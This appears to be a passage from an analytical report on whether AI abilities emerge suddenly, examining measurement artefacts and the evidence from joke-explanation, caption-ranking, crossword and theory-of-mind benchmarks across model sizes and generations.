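Small tests can make steady progress look like a series of jumps. Suppose each new model is really two percentage points better than the last, and testers give each model a different set of 92 pairs, the number in TASTE. The measured difference between consecutive models then has a standard deviation of about seven points. In a series of six models, at least one step will more likely than not look like a gain of ten points or more, and others will probably look like declines. Using the same pairs for every model would reduce this noise but not remove it.

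Gaps between model sizes also make steady improvement look abrupt. The GPT-3 family that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold difference. If accuracy rises by five points with each doubling of size, it rises by about 24 points over that gap, and a chart of the results shows one large step.

Testing only a narrow range of models can also hide a jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) considers a hypothetical case in which people use only models large enough to have an ability, and so never learn how smaller models perform. Tests of research judgement often come close to this. TASTE, for example, covered only recent models, so it couldn't have detected a jump that happened earlier.

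Comparisons with people add another threshold. If experts score 76% on a test and successive models score 68%, 71%, 74%, 77% and 80%, the fourth model is the first to reach the human level, even though it gained no more than the others. Reporting only whether AI has reached that level would therefore make steady improvement look abrupt. The timing also depends on the human score, which is uncertain. At three points per model, it would take four generations to cross the range of 70% to 82% for human agreement on TASTE.

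### Gradual gains with abrupt effects

A smooth rise in judgement can still change research suddenly. Suppose the biomedical team's agent makes decisions on its own and each is right with probability $p$. On average, it makes its first mistake at decision $1/(1-p)$, which is the fifth decision if $p$ is 80%, the twentieth if it is 95% and the hundredth if it is 99%. The last few percentage points of accuracy therefore add the most to how long the agent can work without help.

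Whole projects benefit too, though usually by less than the ten-step example suggests, because researchers can reverse a bad decision. If the agent catches and corrects half of its mistakes, a project of ten decisions succeeds 35% of the time at 80% accuracy and 78% of the time at 95%. The higher accuracy then roughly doubles the number of successful projects instead of multiplying it by more than five. The agents in the NeurIPS projects often failed to correct their mistakes, so their success may depend more on getting each decision right.

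The team's own rules can also create a threshold. It might check every decision until the agent is right 90% of the time, and then check only a few. A rise from 89% to 91% would hardly show on a benchmark, but it would free most of the time people had spent checking. Other teams will have different thresholds, since mistakes are much more serious in a clinical trial than in a short computer experiment. The change should therefore be more gradual across a field than for any one team.

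### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Several of these causes can produce the same curve of scores against model size. The following tests could distinguish between them.

| Possible cause of a jump | Measurement | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring rule | Score the same answers with probabilities | The jump becomes a gradual rise |
| Position bias or unusable answers | Measure preferences with the effect of position removed, and count invalid answers | Preferences change little with size |
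| A small test or missing sizes | Add pairs and intermediate models | The jump shrinks or spreads over several sizes |
| Chance in training | Train each size several times | Models of the same size fall into two groups |
| An abrupt gain in judgement | Do all of the above, and vary the prompt and field | The jump remains at a similar size |

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends similar checks and adds that researchers should look for the mechanism inside the model. Baherwani and colleagues could do this for repeated sequences because the skill depended on a few visible attention patterns. Finding a mechanism will be much harder for research judgement, which has no single right procedure.

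Repeated training is the most expensive check, and nobody is likely to train a leading model ten times for it. Zhao and colleagues reduced the cost by resetting only part of an existing model. Their method would work for the smaller Qwen2.5 models, but it measures how easily a model regains an ability after the reset, and the model may have gained that ability differently the first time.

A cheaper experiment would distinguish learning to judge papers from learning to give valid and consistent answers. Researchers could train each Qwen2.5 model on comparisons that have nothing to do with research, such as which of two short texts mentions more animals, using the same answer format and rewarding correct answers in both orders. They would then test the models on SciJudgeBench. If the smallest model rose from 5% to nearly 62%, most of its gain in the original training probably came from learning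 to give valid and consistent answers. If it rose only to the level of guessing, training on citations probably taught it something about judging papers.

Researchers should also check whether they can predict the scores of larger models, since unpredictability is part of the definition of an emergent ability. On the main citation test, fitting a straight line to the scores of the three smallest untrained models against the logarithm of their size predicts 71% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 95% for the largest. The actual scores were 58.2% and 63.5%. For the trained models, the same method predicts 84% and 92%, but the actual scores were 79.9% and 81.5%. All four predictions are too high because improvement slows as the models get larger, so forecasts based on steep gains among small models can overestimate the scores of large ones.

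## Joke explanation and linguistic riddles

Anthropic suggests that AI's research taste may improve the way its ability to explain jokes did. However, research judgement is closer to judging which of two jokes is better than to explaining a joke. Models now explain many jokes well, but their progress at picking the funnier of two has been less steady.

### How explanation became a test

Early programs ranked jokes without explaining them. Radev, Stent and colleagues (2015), in *Humor in Collective Discourse*, compared a dozen automatic ways of choosing the funniest caption for a cartoon. The funniest captions tended to be negative, to be about people and to be worded like the other entries. A program can measure these features without any information about why a caption is funny. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, see a similar weakness in tests where a model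 only has to decide whether a text is a joke. They consider explanation harder because the model has to state how the joke works.

Google's PaLM model provided an early example of joke explanation. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) describes the PaLM paper (Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) as a qualitative exploration of explanations for jokes without pictures. Individual examples can show that a model can explain some jokes, but not how often it succeeds. Examples alone are also weak evidence about scale, because showing that size made the difference would require explanations of the same jokes from smaller models, and judges who didn't know which model wrote each one.

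### The New Yorker caption contest

Hessel and colleagues built a larger test from the *New Yorker* caption contest. Each week the magazine prints a cartoon without a caption, its editors choose three finalists from thousands of entries, and readers vote for the winner. One cartoon shows unusually large mugs, and the winning caption was "Can you please pass the cow?"

In the matching task, a model has to pick this caption over four that were finalists for other cartoons. In the ranking task, it has to choose between this caption and "Welcome to Insomniacs Anonymous", which also fits the cartoon but was not a finalist. In the explanation task, it has to explain the winning caption's joke, which is that mugs this size would need a whole cow's worth of milk. Someone could explain both captions in the ranking task perfectly and still not know which one readers preferred.

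The models in the table below read human-written descriptions of the cartoons, so they didn't need to interpret the pictures. The human scores come from three people who saw the actual cartoons, two of whom were members of the research team.

| | Matching | Ranking, readers' favourites | Ranking, editors' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| T5-11B, trained on captions alone | 19.4% | 59.4% | 64.5% |
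| T5-11B, trained with descriptions | 70.8% | 62.3% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4, given five examples | 84.5% | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| People | 94.0% | 83.7% | 64.6% |

GPT-4 predicted the editors' choices better than the three people did, but so did T5, a much weaker model. A version of T5 that was never given the cartoon's description did as well as the people. The editors' choices seem fairly predictable from a caption's wording alone, so a high score on this task is little evidence that a model gets the joke. Matching captions to cartoons is a better test, because the version without descriptions could only guess.

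For the explanation task, crowd workers compared pairs of explanations without being told who wrote them. They preferred GPT-4's explanation to GPT-3's in 93% of cases, but preferred the human explanation to GPT-4's in 68%. In an earlier comparison, human explanations had beaten a fine-tuned GPT-3's in 88% of cases. One member of the research team wrote the human explanations, so the human baseline reflects one careful writer.

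GPT-4 usually lost because its explanation got the scene wrong. In one cartoon, two cavepeople in a hole look at a caveman in a cave, and the caption is about disliking modern architecture. GPT-4's explanation treated the hole as the modern architecture, but the joke is that the cave is the modern building.

### Ranking and model size

Two studies compared models of different sizes on both tasks. Hessel and colleagues trained two sizes of T5. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, which can read images, before and after training on humour.

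| Models, from smallest or oldest | Matching | Ranking, readers' favourites |
|---|---|---|
| T5, 770M and 11B, trained | 59.6%, 70.8% | 61.8%, 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B, 32B and 72B, without humour training | 42.7%, 46.7%, 56.0% | 55.1%, 49.9%, 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, same sizes, after humour training | 59.7%, 62.7%, 69.3% | 64.4%, 68.1%, 76.1% |
| GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, given five examples | 57.2%, 63.8%, 84.5% | 55.1%, 55.6%, 73.3% |

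Matching improved with size in both families. Crowd workers also preferred the larger T5 model's explanations in 68.5% of comparisons. Ranking performance hardly changed between the two T5 models or among the Qwen models without humour training.

After humour training, however, the larger Qwen models ranked captions better. Vural and colleagues trained the models on writing about cartoons and step-by-step analyses of captions, then rewarded correct choices and good reasoning. The largest model's ranking score rose by 20 points and the smallest model's by 9. Larger models may learn more about taste from the same training. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 on experimental results, GPT-4.1 also learned more.

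But the advantage of size was less clear on other pairs of captions. When asked to tell a caption in the readers' top ten from one ranked around 1,000th, the trained models scored 56.3%, 62.9% and 62.6%, in order of size. Some of what the largest model learned may apply only to picking out finalists.

Ranking also improved from GPT-3 to GPT-4. To compare the two tasks, we can calculate how much of the gap between guessing and the human score a model closes. This share is $(s-g)/(h-g)$, where $s$ is the model's score, $g$ the score for guessing and $h$ the human score. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, it rose from 50% to 87% on matching and from 15% to 69% on ranking readers' favourites. Ranking therefore gained more, though from a much lower start. The models differ in more than size, so these gains are evidence about model generations rather than the effect of size alone.

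### Good explanations, weak rankings

Models did not clearly keep improving at ranking captions. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a humour expert found that more than 85% of explanations by OpenAI's o1-preview captured the joke. Yet five models, including o1 and GPT-4o, scored only 52% to 69% at telling a top-ten caption from one ranked around 1,000th. Their prompts included five worked examples and o1-preview's explanations of both captions.

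In a separate comparison, adding o1-preview's explanations raised GPT-4o's ranking accuracy from 73% to 76%, while adding GPT-4o's own explanations lowered it to 71%. Zhou and colleagues also told the models to judge as particular kinds of people, such as a literature student or a lawyer. The best of these instructions raised GPT-4o's score by three points, but the sample had only 200 pairs, so the gain could be due to chance.

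Training on readers' preferences helped much more. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions, and its accuracy on new cartoons rose from 67.3% to 82.4%. The model received o1-preview's explanations both before and after training, so better explanations can't account for the gain. It had mainly lacked knowledge of what these readers find funny.

Five experts in the contest averaged 78% on similar pairs. Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor and a member of the research team, scored highest at 85%. The fine-tuned model was therefore roughly as good as an expert, but the comparison is imprecise because the experts judged only 50 of these pairs.

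Captions closer in rank were difficult for both the fine-tuned model and the experts to compare. When one caption ranked in the 30s and the other in the low 300s, the model scored 63% and the experts averaged 62%.

Vural and colleagues tested a later OpenAI model, o3, on the original cartoons. It scored 83.3% on matching but only 62.9% on ranking finalists against other entries. It scored 69% at distinguishing top-ten captions from those ranked around 1,000th, the same as o1 scored in Zhou and colleagues' test. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a harder successor to the tests that started the dispute over emergence, reports about 70% for the older GPT-4 Turbo on pairs of captions.

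These scores aren't fully comparable, because o3 had to interpret the pictures while the others read descriptions. But o3's matching score suggests that it understood most of the pictures, so misreading them probably isn't the main reason for its weak ranking score. Models without special training seem to have made little progress on ranking between GPT-4 Turbo and o3. It is unknown how well the leading models of 2026 would do.

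Whether o3 has reached the human level depends on which people it is compared with. Vural and colleagues also tested 21 people without special experience, who averaged 53% on matching and 66% on ranking. o3 is far better than they were at matching and slightly worse at ranking. Hessel and colleagues tested three people, who did much better on both tasks.

Vural and colleagues tested a professional captionist, who scored 100% on both, but only 60% and 40% on the two kinds of pairs ranked by readers. They attribute this to the difference between editors' taste and popular taste. The captionist may also have remembered some of the finalists.

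Explaining jokes seems to depend more on general reasoning. Narad, Suresh and Chen (2025), in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, scored models' explanations of about 300 captions against experts' lists of the elements that make each joke work. Progress in scientific and mathematical reasoning carried over to explaining jokes, even for models whose reasoning training covered only those subjects. Giving models more test-time compute had mixed results.

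Good explanations may also improve ranking only up to a limit. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, trained some models directly on texts and people's choices between them, and others only on scores for written criteria and programmed checks. They estimate that criteria and checks can capture 61% to 85% of predictable preferences in humour, creative writing and peer review, and at least 85% in law and mathematics. A judge that relies only on stated reasons would miss the remainder, though the researchers don't claim that it is knowledge people can't express.

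### New, topical and broken jokes

Loakman and colleagues tested how well language models explain 600 written jokes, divided equally among puns on a word with two meanings, puns on similar sounds, jokes about news and popular culture, and other jokes from Reddit. They used a larger and a smaller model from each of four families, and counted an explanation as good if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for both accuracy and completeness.

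The larger models had about 5.5 times the smaller models' odds of giving a good explanation. GPT-4o did best, but no model was reliable on every type of joke. Puns on words with two meanings were the easiest, probably because they don't rely on how words sound, and a model that learns from text has only indirect information about sound.

Larger models had the biggest advantage on jokes about news and popular culture. One joke suggests that a detergent company could afford a Super Bowl advertisement because teenagers were eating its laundry pods. The larger versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama identified the 2018 craze behind it, but GPT-4o Mini instead explained that teenagers are messy eaters. A small model can fail at a joke like this because it lacks one fact, even if it can explain other jokes.

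The models had probably seen many of these jokes during training, though explanations of them were rarer online. Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, tried to reduce this problem with 128 newly collected puns and a pun-free rewrite of each. They measured detection with F1, which combines how many of the puns a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one. GPT-4o's best F1 fell from 93% on a standard collection to 87% on the new one. RoBERTa, a smaller model trained on the standard collection, fell from 92.5% to 64% because its high score had depended heavily on patterns in that collection.

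Zangari and Marcuzzo then broke 200 puns by replacing the punning word. For example, in "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", a play on "drag on", they replaced "dragon" with "wyvern", "prolong", "brag gone" or "tick", none of which leaves a working pun.

GPT-4o, the best model overall, correctly rejected only 33% of the puns broken with similar-sounding nonsense. Its highest rate was 59%, when the replacement was a synonym of the hidden meaning, such as "prolong". All seven models correctly labelled about 80% or more of ordinary sentences as containing no pun, so they didn't call everything a pun.

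Five English speakers examined 80 of GPT-4o's wrong answers. In 66 of them, the sentence did not support one of the meanings that the model claimed to find. In 50, the model had paired words that don't look or sound enough alike. The results show that a model can fluently explain a joke that isn't there, though the tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Cryptic crossword clues

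Cryptic crosswords test wordplay with less room for differences in taste, because a clue normally has one correct answer. Each clue combines a definition with instructions for building the answer. *Decrypting Cryptic Crosswords* (2021) gives the example "But everything's really trivial, initially, for a transformer model (4)". The solver reads "initially" as an instruction to take the first letters of the four words before it, which spell BERT, the name of a transformer language model.

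*Cryptonite* (2021) introduces a large test of cryptic crossword clues and reports that the best human solvers get almost every one right. It also reports that a T5 model was much more accurate on answers that had appeared often in its training data, so a fair test needs answers that were not in that data.

In *Language Models are Crossword Solvers* (2024), Claude 3 Sonnet solved 12.9% of a sample of Cryptonite clues and GPT-4 Turbo solved 23.5%, both above the previous best result. On ordinary crossword clues from the *New York Times*, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 37.7% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.2%. Larger models generally did better, but the comparison included models from several developers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of size.

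These scores are from June 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. A solver can check a candidate answer against both the definition and the wordplay, so later models may have gained a lot from reasoning at length.

### How long the improvements took

The periods below run between tests or publications, since the models had often existed for some time before anyone tested them.

| Ability | Earlier result | Later result | Time to competence | Kind of evidence |
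|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining jokes without pictures | No comparable score | PaLM's explanations, 2022 | Unknown | Individual examples |
| Explaining cartoon captions | Fine-tuned GPT-3 lost to a person in 88% of cases, around January 2023 | Expert approved over 85% of o1-preview's explanations, February 2025 | About two years | Model generations, with different measures |
| Matching captions to cartoons | GPT-3 scored 57%, around January 2023 | GPT-4 scored 84.5%, May 2023 | About four months, from a partial ability | Model generations, supported by size comparisons |
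| Ranking captions without special training | GPT-3 scored 55%, around January 2023 | GPT-4 scored 73%, May 2023 | Still below the 84% scored by people | Model generations, with little gain in size comparisons |
| Rejecting broken puns | No comparable score | GPT-4o scored 33% to 59%, September 2025 | Not reached in this test | One group of models |
| Solving cryptic clues | Earlier systems scored below 12.9% | GPT-4 Turbo scored 23.5%, June 2024 | Not reached by June 2024 | Mixed model sizes and developers |

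The two-year figure for explaining captions is a rough estimate, because GPT-3's explanations had to beat a human writer's, while o1-preview's only had to satisfy an expert. A model's explanations can be sound and still lose most comparisons with a good writer's, so part of the apparent improvement may come from the easier standard.

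## Theory-of-mind tests

Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want, is another skill that early language models lacked and later ones seemed to have. Psychologists had standard tests for it long before language models existed, so the models' record on it is easier to follow than their record on jokes. Critics have also kept changing the tests to find out what passing them shows.

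### The false-belief test

In the early 1980s, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story about a boy called Maxi. He and his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother eats a piece and puts the rest in a green cupboard. The children were asked where Maxi would look for the chocolate when he came home.

The answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi didn't see his mother put the chocolate in the green one. A child who says "green" has confused where the chocolate is with where Maxi believes it is. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, report that none of the children aged three to four chose the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

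Psychologists call this an unexpected-transfer test. In the other common kind, the unexpected-contents test, a container holds something that its label doesn't mention. For example, Sam finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn. If she only reads the label, she should believe that the bag contains chocolate.

### Scores before and after controls

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave 11 models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, 20 tasks of each kind. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote new stories for the tasks so that models could not answer by recalling published ones.

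A model could pass an ordinary false-belief test by assuming that the main character is always wrong. Kosinski therefore added to each story three versions in which the character's belief is true. In these versions of the popcorn story, Sam looks inside the bag, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains and she believes him. Kosinski then swapped the popcorn and chocolate in the original and the three new versions, making eight stories. After each one, the model had to complete a sentence about the bag's real contents and another about Sam's belief. It was counted as solving the task only if all 16 completions were right.

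Kosinski published the first version of the study, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), without these controls. He added them and corrected some of the stories after reviewers and other researchers criticized the study.

| Model | Original stories | Revised stories | Revised stories with true-belief controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci-002 (January 2022) | 70% | – | 5% |
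| GPT-3 davinci-003 (November 2022) | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) | – | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 95% | – | 75% |

GPT-4 and davinci-003 scored almost equally well on the original stories, but were 55 points apart with the controls. Most of this gap was not visible on the easier test because a model that tended to expect false beliefs could do well on it.

Models with up to 6.7 billion parameters solved no tasks in the final version, while the largest models solved some. But size can't explain the rise from 5% to 20%, since both davinci models have an estimated 175 billion parameters. As in the earlier ten-step example, all-or-nothing scoring makes the last rise look steeper. If answers were independent, accuracies of about 83%, 90% and 98% on single prompts would produce the scores of 5%, 20% and 75%.

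GPT-4's score of 75% on Kosinski's theory-of-mind tests matched the average for six-year-olds in a review of 178 studies. The comparison is approximate because Kosinski's scoring was stricter than in most studies of children.

### Ullman's alterations and Kosinski's reply

Soon after the first version appeared, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed one or two details in each of two of Kosinski's stories. One was the story about Sam's popcorn. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. Ullman tested the davinci-003 version of GPT-3.5, which had passed both original stories.

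| Change to the story | Probability the model gave to the wrong belief |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark has phoned John to say that he will move the cat | 97% |
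| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

The answers also depended on how Ullman asked. In the transparent-bag version, the model answered that Sam believed the bag held chocolate, but it favoured popcorn when completing a sentence about what she was delighted to find and loved eating. An accidental extra space in the story reversed the second answer.

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but can't do 213 × 261, it would be odd to credit it with 99% of the ability to multiply, because the failure suggests that it memorised answers instead of learning a method.

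Kosinski replied that eight examples built from two stories don't show how often a model fails. He added that a model can fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. It might not understand what "transparent" implies, just as a child may miss a question in an intelligence test because it contains an unfamiliar word.

The reply is right that Ullman's examples can't give a failure rate. But trouble with transparency doesn't explain why the model answered incorrectly when Sam had written the label herself. Kosinski's own controls also support Ullman's view of this model, since including them lowered its score from 60% to 20%. The controls support Ullman's view much less for GPT-4. In the popcorn story, GPT-4 gave the right answer 88.5% of the time when Sam had looked in the bag, and 99.6% of the time when her cousin had told her.

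### How people do on the same tests

Ullman assumed that his changes would not trouble anyone who has a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, tested this assumption by giving altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. GPT models also did poorly on them, as Ullman had found. A model's wrong answer to an altered story is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks a theory of mind than it first seems, at least for the alterations that people also find hard.

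On ordinary false-belief stories, including newly written ones, people, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B all scored close to 100%. Their scores differed more on other tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising irony and hints, but worse at recognising a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. In one story, Jill has just bought new curtains, and Lisa tells her they are horrible. The GPT models were asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer was no, but they usually replied that the story didn't include this information.

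LLaMA2-70B beat people on this test. When Strachan and colleagues instead asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered every item correctly. Further changes to the stories suggested that LLaMA2-70B had done well because it tended to assume the speaker didn't know, regardless of the story. The original question had therefore underestimated GPT-4, because it answered cautiously, and overestimated LLaMA2-70B.

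### Stating a belief and predicting behaviour

People rarely need to state what someone else believes, but they often use that belief to predict what the person will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested these two abilities separately, using 1,147 two-sentence stories about everyday life. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each model had to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable. Guessing gives 50% on each question.

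| Model | Knows about the mould? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 76.4% | 25.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 93.5% | 35.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0% | 40.6% | 22.3% |

Stronger models did better, but the gap remained. GPT-5 scored over 95% on the first question and at least 30% lower on the second. The reasoning model o1-preview had the best score on the second question, 84.1%. The larger of the two Qwen models did better on the first two questions and worse on the third.

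Guessing would give a score of about 50%. The models that scored far below that consistently expected Mary to act as if she knew about the mould, often after saying that she didn't. But the first column may overstate the models' ability. The main character lacks the crucial information in every story, so a model that always answered "no" to the first question would score 100%. Adding stories in which Mary has looked inside the can would show how much of the gap in scores comes from a tendency to answer "no".

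### Model size and the word "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues ran the most careful test of whether larger models do better on theory-of-mind tasks. They tested 17 open-weight models from six families, ranging from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. The test has 12 stories with 16 versions each, or 192 in total. In one story, Ed leaves his keys in the hall, and Seana moves them to the study.

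The versions differ in four ways. Ed either sees Seana move the keys or doesn't. The final sentence is either "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the". The other two differences are in the order in which the story mentions the rooms, so a model can't do well by always choosing the first or last one. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to "hall" and "study" and counted the more probable word as its answer, which avoids invalid answers. For some of the models, they could also search the published training data to confirm that it did not contain the test.

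They then used a regression to estimate how size, training and wording affect the log-odds of a right answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of a right answer. Each additional billion parameters raised the log-odds by 0.05 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.07). Ten billion more parameters would therefore multiply the odds by $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, enough to raise $p$ from 50% to about 62%.

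This estimate assumes that every extra billion parameters has the same effect. Going from 1 to 7 billion would multiply the odds by only 1.35, while going from 32 to 70 billion would multiply them by 6.7, even though the first is a much larger relative increase. The estimate is a convenient summary but a poor basis for forecasting how larger models will perform.

It also combines two opposite trends, since larger models did much better when the character had a false belief but worse when the belief was true. This is clearest in the four sizes of OLMo 2, a model family whose developer publishes the training data. These are their scores at the end of pre-training, the first and longest stage of training.

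| Character's belief and final sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| False, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| Average of the four | 52% | 57% | 64% | 73% |

The average score rises steadily with model size, but no model is good at all four. The 13-billion-parameter model is right on 94% of false-belief stories that end with "thinks", above the 83% people scored on false-belief stories overall. But when Ed watches the keys move, it is right on only 19% of the same stories, usually predicting that he will believe something he has just seen to be untrue.

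A better measure of whether a model tracks what Ed saw is how much more often it chooses the old location when he missed the move than when he watched it. A model that always chose the same location, or guessed, would score zero.

| Final sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Goes to get" | 2 points | 4 points | 44 points | 58 points |
| "Thinks" | 4 points | 25 points | 13 points | 33 points |

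By this measure, size helps with both wordings, though less reliably with "thinks". The fall from 25 to 13 points could be due to chance, because each score comes from only 48 versions of 12 stories. The two largest models are clearly sensitive to what Ed saw, but the word "thinks" also makes them much more likely to choose the old location.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest a reason for this. People tend to say "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" when they doubt it or know it is wrong, and "Alex knows" when they agree. A model that learns this pattern from text will treat "thinks" as a hint that the belief is false. To test this, they measured how a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's internal activity differed between sentences with "thinks" and sentences with "goes to get". Adding this difference while the model read "goes to get" stories made it better at false beliefs and worse at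 true ones. Subtracting it from "thinks" stories had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the wording causes much of the problem.

The influence of "thinks" doesn't necessarily show that models lack theory of mind, since people's answers shift in a similar way. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open-weight models, for this point. That study also found that the effect of the wording grows with model size, whereas in the sample of 17 models it was about equally strong at every size.

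Further training to follow instructions improved scores overall and partly corrected the weakness on false-belief stories with "goes to get". Training to reason also raised the overall estimate, but it worsened that weakness and lowered scores on true beliefs. The scores came directly from next-word probabilities, so the reasoning models apparently had no chance to reason before answering. Their results may therefore be weak evidence of how they perform in normal use.

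### Newer models on altered and interactive tests

Models handle most of Ullman's alterations when they can reason before answering. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on seven of the eight alterations, because the original stories might have been in newer models' training data. They gave full marks for a correct answer with correct reasoning, and half marks for a near miss or a mistake that the model later corrected.

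| Alteration (two stories each) | Claude, reasoning | Claude, no reasoning | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok 3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent container with a false label | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Character can't read | 100% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Trusted friend reveals the contents | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Character wrote the label | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
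| Object moved between transparent containers | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Object moved from on top of one thing to another | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Character hears about the move | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With only two stories per alteration, the differences between models mean little. But every model did badly on the same two alterations. In both, the object is in plain view when the character returns, so he should see where it is. De Haan and colleagues think models fail because they can't picture the scene. The models may instead recognise a familiar plot and give its usual answer. In its reasoning about one of the failed stories, Claude labelled the situation a classic false-belief task.

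Lack of knowledge about transparency is an unlikely explanation, since most of the models did well when the transparent container had a false label. The question could also be ambiguous, because a person might still expect to find the object in its old place until he looks around the room. Testing people on the same stories would help settle this.

Another experiment, in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), tested whether knowing an object's true location distorts a model's prediction of where someone else believes it is. GPT-5 assigned the correct container a probability of about 100% at low, medium and high reasoning effort. GPT-4o assigned it 43% in one condition and about 77% in others, and GPT-4o mini assigned it 12% to 35%.

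Interactive tests are harder because a model has to create a belief instead of reading about one. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on goals such as making one character believe that an object is in a room when it is somewhere else. The models could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but they couldn't tell the characters anything. To create a false belief, a model might let a character see an object, send her out of the room and then move it.

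GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro formed a middle group, well ahead of two older Claude Haiku models. GPT-5's success also varied more than people's when the same tasks were set in different situations, such as a hospital or a wedding. The human score comes from 40 people who had already passed two simple tasks of the same kind. These participants dragged objects on a screen, whereas the models worked with text, so the comparison is only rough.

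Both people and models were worse at creating false beliefs than true ones. Most models were also worse at creating false beliefs than at answering questions about equivalent stories, but GPT-5 did about equally well at both. A good score on written questions can therefore overstate how well a model can use its understanding of beliefs, though this gap may be closing.

These tests cover models only up to GPT-5 and its contemporaries. The date at which models appear to succeed depends heavily on the test. On Kosinski's original stories, a model seemed to have nearly mastered false beliefs by November 2022. With true-belief controls, the same model solved only a fifth of the tasks, so the first score greatly overstated its ability. The low scores that followed were a poor guide to how later models would do. GPT-4 reached 75% with the controls in June 2023, and reasoning models later passed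 most of Ullman's alterations, though not the two with the object in plain view.

### What a pass shows

Researchers who accept all these scores can still disagree about whether models have a theory of mind. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to research on animals, where scientists try to rule out simpler explanations first. Models learn from human feedback and from text written by people who have a theory of mind, so they could pass the tests by matching patterns. Pang and colleagues propose tests that differ from published ones in structure, not only in characters and objects. They also predict that a model trained on false-belief tests would wrongly attribute a false belief to a character when a container is transparent. This resembles one of the remaining failures, which is harder to interpret because people also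 make mistakes on altered stories.

Kosinski answers that children also seem to develop theory of mind partly through stories and conversations about what people think, so learning from such material is no reason to dismiss the result. He also thinks a superficial pattern is unlikely to produce the right answers across eight versions of a story when those answers differ between versions. This argument is much stronger for GPT-4 than for the earlier models, which failed the controls.

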